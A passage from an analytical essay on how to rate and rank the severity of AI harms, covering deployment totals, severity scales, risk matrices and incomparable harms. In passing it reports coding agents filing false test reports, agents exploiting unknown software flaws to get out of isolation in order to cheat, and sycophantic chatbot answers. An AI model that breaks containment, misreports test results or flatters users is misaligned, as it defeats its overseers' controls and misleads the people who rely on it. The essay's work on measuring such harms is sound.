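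The reply is more convincing for errors that spread. A software supplier can assume that any update might crash any computer, and so send each update to 1% of customers first and wait before sending it to the rest. This is a good use of the consequence form because it limits the damage without an estimate of how often updates are faulty, as long as the fault appears during the wait and the supplier can stop the release.

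To stop mild failures from escalating, developers can try to keep an agent from reaching anything valuable, however much it cheats. OpenAI tried this by isolating its agents, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software it had let them use. Developers could still rely on containment, but they would need evidence that the barriers can withstand agents trying to get through them. OpenAI recommends using several independent barriers and continuing to test them.

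Containment does much less against harm that adds up. A flattering answer reaches the user through the chatbot's normal channel, and a false test report reaches the developer the same way. A staged release might limit how many people receive bad answers, but only if someone notices they are bad, and users in OpenAI's small trial liked the model.

### Choosing what to assign severity to

These disagreements are partly about what is being judged mild or severe. DeepMind's reviewers defined severe harm as harm from a single incident. If each sycophantic conversation is an incident, the April 2025 update may never have come close to their threshold. If the whole update is one incident, it might have come close, depending on how much harm each conversation did.

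Evaluators can rate the severity of a single event when its harm is complete once it happens and doesn't depend on how often similar events happen elsewhere. Rating events individually is useful for decisions about individual actions, such as whether to require a person's approval before the coding agent deletes a table. It is also useful for losses that a company couldn't survive even once, because a low average loss wouldn't prevent one of them from putting the company out of business.

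For a decision about releasing a model, the whole deployment is usually a better choice. One update can give every user the same fault at the same time, so the developer needs to know the total. If N users have an average of k conversations each, a share f of the conversations goes wrong and each failure does harm h, the total is

H = N × k × f × h

Evaluators who estimate the total harm from a mild fault have to state the number of users and the period, because doubling either doubles the total even though the model hasn't changed. A fault that is tolerable in a trial with 1,000 users may be intolerable in a release to 500 million.

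A chain of events is the right thing to score when one failure makes a worse one possible. DeepMind's reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which today's model weakens a company's safety checks, perhaps just because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. The first failure may do no direct harm, in which case an evaluator who scored it alone would give it a severity of zero.

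False test reports can vary widely in severity. Suppose the agent files 100,000 of them a year. Each normally costs the company $15, but one in 10,000 hides a broken backup, and the company later loses $1 million of data as a result.

| What severity is assigned to | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| One false report | Direct cost only | $15 |
| One false report and its later effects | $15 + ($1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) | $115 on average |
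| A year of false reports and their effects | 100,000 × $115 | $11.5 million |

The company has to make the same choice for all the failures it compares. If it ranks one false report below one lost database and then concludes that a year of false reports matters less than a year of lost databases, it has switched from comparing single failures to comparing yearly totals. It also has to count each loss only once, so if it includes the $1 million under lost databases, it can't add it to the cost of false reports as well.

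Evaluators also need a rule for where to stop tracing a failure's consequences, since almost any error could eventually contribute to a disaster. They could adapt the nuclear rule mentioned earlier, that an ordinary event mustn't become a serious accident unless something else fails independently, by including any later harm that a failure can cause without an independent fault. But a fault isn't independent just because it existed beforehand. The software flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face existed before the agents found them, but the agents went looking for those flaws in order to cheat, so the intrusion should count toward the severity of cheating.

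## Whether AI harms can be ranked on one severity scale

After deciding whether to rate a single failure or a whole deployment, evaluators still have to compare different kinds of harm. The company with the coding agent can rank a lost database and a false test report in dollars, because both cost it money. A chatbot with millions of users can injure people, cost them money, expose their secrets or manipulate them, and these harms have no obvious common unit. Without a way to rank them, evaluators can't say that their bounding case is at least as bad as everything else in the class.

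### What a single scale requires

A ranking of harms from mildest to worst has to be complete, meaning that for any two harms, either one is worse or they are equally bad. It also has to be transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Such a ranking is ordinal, so it gives the order of the harms but not how far apart they are. Evaluators can add and multiply measured amounts, such as deaths or dollars, because these also show the size of the gaps.

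Adding severity ranks gives meaningless totals, because different sets of numbers can express the same order and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one set. Suppose evaluators number three harms 1, 2 and 3, from least to most severe. One agent causes the second harm twice, and another causes the first and third harms once each, so both agents total 4. If evaluators number the harms 1, 2 and 100 instead, the totals are 4 and 101, and the second agent looks worse. If they use 1, 50 and 51, the totals are 100 and 52, and the first agent looks worse.

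An ordinal ranking is enough to establish that no failure in a class does more harm than the bounding case, but not to calculate expected harm or the bound F × H, because both multiply a frequency by an amount of harm.

### Scales in use

Google DeepMind leaves it to society to set a threshold for severe harm, and some legislatures have set one in deaths and dollars. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither ranks the deaths against the damage, but because either is enough to cross the threshold, each implies a rough exchange rate of about $20 million per person killed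 or seriously injured in California and $10 million in New York.

National risk assessments use finer scales. The British government's *National Risk Register* (2023), which covers threats such as pandemics and floods, has five levels of impact. For deaths, the lowest level is one to eight and the highest is more than 1,000. For economic cost, the levels run from millions of pounds to tens of billions.

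Several AI harm scales build on the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Annotators using *CSETv0*, an early CSET taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, gave each incident one overall severity rating, from negligible to critical. An incident was rated severe if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or significantly disrupted financial, political or other interests across a region or country. Near misses counted too, so a car that almost killed someone could get the same rating as one that did. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a later CSET framework that sorts harms by type and leaves measures of their severity and spread to future work.

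MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* adds explicit cut-offs to categories based on CSET's. Experts used the scale to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The table shows three of the full scale's ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
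| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

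Ranking harms by these levels produces some odd comparisons. A breach of 2 million people's data is at level 4 and an accident that kills 50 people is at level 3, so the breach counts as worse. The implied value of a life also changes along the scale. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, while level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. A loss of $50 billion has no level. The designers probably wanted round numbers that grow quickly and didn't mean to price lives, but evaluators who used the levels to choose a bounding case would rely on those prices.

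MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. This avoids adding unlike harms together, but it gives an incident at level 3 in one category the same rating as one at level 3 in all ten. Another version of the scale, in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, now covers 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm. It applies to individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

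Some developers and researchers avoid a single scale. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists five dimensions of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy). The company's *Building safeguards for Claude* says these aren't a formal grading system. Campos and colleagues want society to state the risk it will accept as probability times severity, but suggest different measures for different fields, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and casualties for biological risks. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would instead limit the probability of a particular scenario, for example to a 10% chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Neither approach requires anyone to decide whether a cyberattack is worse than an epidemic, so neither identifies a single worst case.

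### Combining severity with likelihood

Organisations often rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of severity and likelihood a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks get the same rating. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

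Suppose a risk matrix has two levels of likelihood, divided at 50% a year, and two levels of loss, divided at $50,000. A 60% chance of losing $15,000 rates medium, because the likelihood is high and the loss is low. A 38% chance of losing $38,000 rates low, because both figures are below the dividing lines. Yet the risk rated low has the larger expected loss, $14,440 compared with $9,000.

Cox showed that when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Coding agents fit this pattern, since they often file false reports and rarely delete databases. A matrix's coarse levels can therefore mislead a company even when all its losses are in dollars.

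### Why different kinds of harm are hard to rank

Money can make up for a financial loss but not for a death. People may not notice a loss of autonomy, because successful manipulation can leave them satisfied. Damage to an election has no single victim. One failure can also cause several kinds of harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud and pushed many of them into debt. It disproportionately accused immigrants because it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Repaying the money would address the debt but not the discrimination.

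Severity may depend on how badly a harm affects each person or on how many people it affects, and the two can conflict. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching. If he is right, small harms to many people don't always add up to something worse than one person's agony, so evaluators can't measure severity by multiplying harm per person by the number of people. But societies let people drive to the cinema, accepting a small risk of death for convenience, which is hard to defend if no amount of convenience can outweigh a death.

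Reversibility matters too. PocketOS could rebuild some of its lost bookings from emails and payment records, but a person whose private messages become public can't make them private again. Evaluators could treat reversibility as a separate dimension or give permanent harms extra weight, and the two methods might produce different rankings.

The same loss can also be worse for some people than for others. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere, and that unequal performance across groups may cause deeper resentment where a group has a history of mistreatment. They still recommend graded severity scales, but expect people's appetite for risk to depend on whether the scale measures lives lost or quality of life.

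People may not even agree on what counts as harm. At CSET, Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones such as injury, and most consistently recognised death as a harm. In one incident they reviewed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call this an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee or the fans.

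### Four harms on three dimensions

The table below gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for four chatbot failures on physical harm, money and autonomy. The last three columns show each failure's total with equal weights, with money counted twice, and with autonomy counted three times.

| Failure | Physical | Money | Autonomy | Equal weights | Money doubled | Autonomy tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
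| Outage of a service that businesses rely on | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 21 | 16 |
| Encouraging a user to self-harm | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Manipulating a user's decisions | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Small data leak | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Each set of weights ranks a different failure first. The outage overtakes encouraged self-harm once money is weighted more than 1.125 times as heavily as the other dimensions, so two evaluators who agree on every score could still choose different bounding cases because their weights differ slightly.

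Only one of the six pairs stays in the same order whatever the weights. The outage is at least as bad as the leak on every dimension and worse on two, so it dominates the leak. In every other pair, each failure is worse than the other on at least one dimension. For example, the leak is milder than encouraged self-harm on two dimensions but does more financial harm, so it ranks as more severe if financial harm counts for more than five times as much as the other dimensions. Dominance therefore gives these failures a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered.

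Dominance can also be judged from scores that only rank the harms and don't measure their size. If evaluators replaced the money scores 1, 3 and 9 with 1, 2 and 50, the totals would change but the outage would still dominate the leak.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to extend such a partial order without settling on exact weights. His method, set out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later work, considers a range of acceptable weights and keeps only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Suppose everyone accepts that no dimension counts for more than twice as much as any other. Encouraged self-harm then always ranks above manipulation, and manipulation always ranks above the leak. Four of the six pairs now have a fixed order, but the outage still can't be ranked against encouraged self-harm or manipulation.

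### Unknown weights and harms with no ranking

Evaluators may fail to rank the outage against encouraged self-harm only because they haven't worked out how much each dimension matters. They could learn more about the consequences, ask the people affected or think longer. Sen calls such a ranking tentatively incomplete, because further work might complete it. He distinguishes it from an assertively incomplete ranking, in which evaluators have concluded after reflection that some of the harms can't be ranked against each other.

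Sometimes each evaluator has a complete ranking but the group doesn't. The table shows three evaluators who accept the same scores but weight them differently.

| Evaluator | Weights for physical, money and autonomy | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 1 | Outage (21), self-harm (14), manipulation (9) |
| Second | 1, 1, 2 | Self-harm (16), manipulation (15), outage (14) |
| Third | 1, 2, 4 | Manipulation (30), outage (27), self-harm (23) |

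Two of the three evaluators think the outage is worse than encouraged self-harm, two think encouraged self-harm is worse than manipulation, and two think manipulation is worse than the outage. These majority judgements form a cycle, so no failure ranks as the worst. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. More information about the failures wouldn't solve it, though the evaluators might change their weights after discussion.

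There may also be no correct ranking. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended this possibility in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not the other. An evaluator might think neither the outage nor encouraged self-harm is worse. If the two were equally bad, an outage that cost slightly less would be milder than the self-harm. But the evaluator may still think neither is worse, in which case the original two weren't equally bad.

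The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such options aren't equal but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Applied to the chatbot, her argument starts with an outage so brief that it is clearly milder than encouraged self-harm, then lengthens it in small steps until it is very serious. No single step seems able to make two comparable harms incomparable, so the long outage must still be comparable with encouraged self-harm, even if it is not worse, milder or equally bad.

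A critic can reply that reasoning by small steps is unreliable, since similar reasoning seems to show that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, has suggested that many of these cases are vague because "worse than", like "heap", has no sharp boundary.

If two harms are incommensurable or on a par, neither is at least as bad as the other, so neither can be the other's bounding case. Evaluators who keep looking for the right weights are then wasting time they could spend testing both failures. If a correct ranking exists but the weights are unknown, evaluators can't identify a bounding case yet, but research could reveal one.

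### The case for ranking anyway

The best argument for a single scale is that decisions involve trade-offs whether or not anyone states them. A developer that spends $2 million on preventing outages and $200,000 on preventing its AI from encouraging self-harm has made a trade-off between them. Stating the weights lets other people criticise them, and using the same weights for every decision can prevent waste. Suppose a government spends $20 million for each life it saves in one programme and $1 million in another, and could expand the second at the same cost per life. Moving $20 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save twenty.

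Governments already use such exchange rates. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.2 million when it compared the costs and benefits of its projects. The figure reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for that price. Officials need a figure like this to decide consistently how much to spend on safer roads, though many people find it uncomfortable.

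A defender of bounding arguments can add that evaluators only need to know which harm in a class is worst. They don't have to rank the rest or work out how much worse one harm is than another. In some classes the worst harm is obvious, since hardly anyone would hesitate to rank an attack that killed thousands of people above a leaked email address.

A severity scale can reasonably be used to set priorities, but choosing to test for one harm first doesn't establish that it is worse. A developer deciding whether to test first for outages or for encouragement of self-harm can reasonably pick one without ranking them, just as people choose a career without believing that the alternative would have been worse. If the developer then drops the second test because the first covered the worse harm, it is relying on a ranking that its choice didn't justify. A regulator that weighted the same scores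 slightly differently might reach the opposite conclusion.

A single severity scale works best when the comparison is already easy because one harm is worse on every dimension. To rank harms that differ in kind, evaluators have to weight the dimensions, so the ranking depends on the weights they choose.

### Rankings from incident data

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for ranking AI harms that needs only an ordinal ranking of severity. The researchers used 816 expert annotations of real incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of harm involving AI and algorithms. Each annotation recorded a kind of harm and a group that suffered it. The researchers ranked nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. A kind of harm scored higher if it fell more often on groups near the top. Political and economic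 harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

The scores depend on who suffers a harm, not how badly. Under this order, a trivial harm to the general public counts for more than the death of an artist. Vei and colleagues call the order illustrative and let users choose their own, but every user has to supply a complete order.

Although the researchers wanted to avoid assuming equal distances between ranks, their formula simplifies to

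score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

where the lowest of the nine groups has rank 1 and the highest has rank 9. A score of 0.85 therefore means an average rank of about 8. Averaging ranks treats each step between neighbouring groups as the same size, which an ordinal ranking doesn't justify.

The researchers swapped randomly chosen neighbouring groups up to five times to check how much the order of the groups mattered. The ranking of harms barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But five swaps are too few to move the general public from the top of the list to the bottom, which would take eight. Across all possible orders of the groups, the scores for physical harm and for political and economic harm each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking of harms is therefore stable if people roughly agree about which groups matter most, but it could change completely if they don't.

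Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used MIT's records of 1,498 incidents, which include severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident. For each kind, they counted the incidents at each of five severity levels in all three sets of ratings, then calculated multidimensional versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental harm ranked first on both main indices, followed by infrastructure harm.

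These indices measure how unevenly incidents are distributed across the five severity levels, and Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity. A kind of harm whose 100 incidents all have the lowest rating gets a high value, while one with 20 incidents at each level gets zero, although many more of its incidents are serious. Environmental harm came first largely because almost all of its incidents had low ratings. When the researchers scored direct severity alone, environmental harm came last and malicious content first, and the order of all ten kinds was the exact reverse of their order on one of the main indices.

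The study's three dimensions are also different ways the same kind of harm can happen, so combining them doesn't require weighing injury against money or autonomy. Incident records can show how often annotators gave each rating, but not how much weight each kind of harm should get.

### A set of bounding cases

When harms have only a partial order, evaluators usually need several bounding cases. For every harm in the class, these cases must include either that harm or one that dominates it. If no two harms have identical scores, the smallest such set consists of all the harms that no other harm dominates.

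The set must include every undominated harm, because no other harm covers it. Together, the undominated harms also cover all the rest. Evaluators can start from any dominated harm, move to one that dominates it, and repeat. Each step leads to a worse harm, so they never return to an earlier one, and in a finite class they must eventually reach an undominated harm. That harm dominates every harm they passed through, including the first.

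In the chatbot example, the set excludes only the leak, so evaluators still have three bounding cases for four failures: the outage, encouraged self-harm and manipulation. Agreeing on even a rough range of weights can reduce that number. If they accept that no dimension counts for more than twice as much as any other, encouraged self-harm also covers manipulation, and two bounding cases are enough.

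Adding dimensions makes dominance rarer. Suppose 20 harms have random scores that are independent across dimensions. On one dimension, there is a single worst harm. On two, the average number of undominated harms is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

With three dimensions the average is about 7, and with five, the number on Anthropic's list, it is about 14. These averages assume random scores. Real harms that are bad in one way are often bad in others, which would make the set smaller. Still, evaluators who score harm on more dimensions will probably need more bounding cases.

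Inventing a failure that combines the worst score on each dimension would restore a single bounding case. In the example, it would score 9 for physical harm, 9 for money and 7 for autonomy. This is at least as high as all four failures on every dimension, but with equal weights the total is 25, almost twice that of the worst real failure. A company could use the invented failure to plan for consequences, but couldn't test how often it happens, because no single failure of the chatbot does all of this harm.

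If the scores are measured amounts, evaluators can also bound each dimension separately and avoid weights altogether. The bound F × H then applies to each dimension in turn. If Hⱼ is the greatest harm that any failure in the class does on dimension j, expected harm on that dimension, Eⱼ, satisfies

Eⱼ ≤ F × Hⱼ

A developer could set separate bounds for injury, financial loss and loss of autonomy, much as Campos and colleagues suggest using different measures for different fields. Each bound may be loose, and the developer still has to find F, the total frequency of the class.

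Dominance can't establish F, because it compares only how much harm each failure does when it happens. If leaks happened often enough, they could still do more total financial harm than outages. Dominance also doesn't show that the same safeguard works against both. Backup servers can keep a service running during an outage, but they don't stop leaks and may give attackers another copy of the data to steal.
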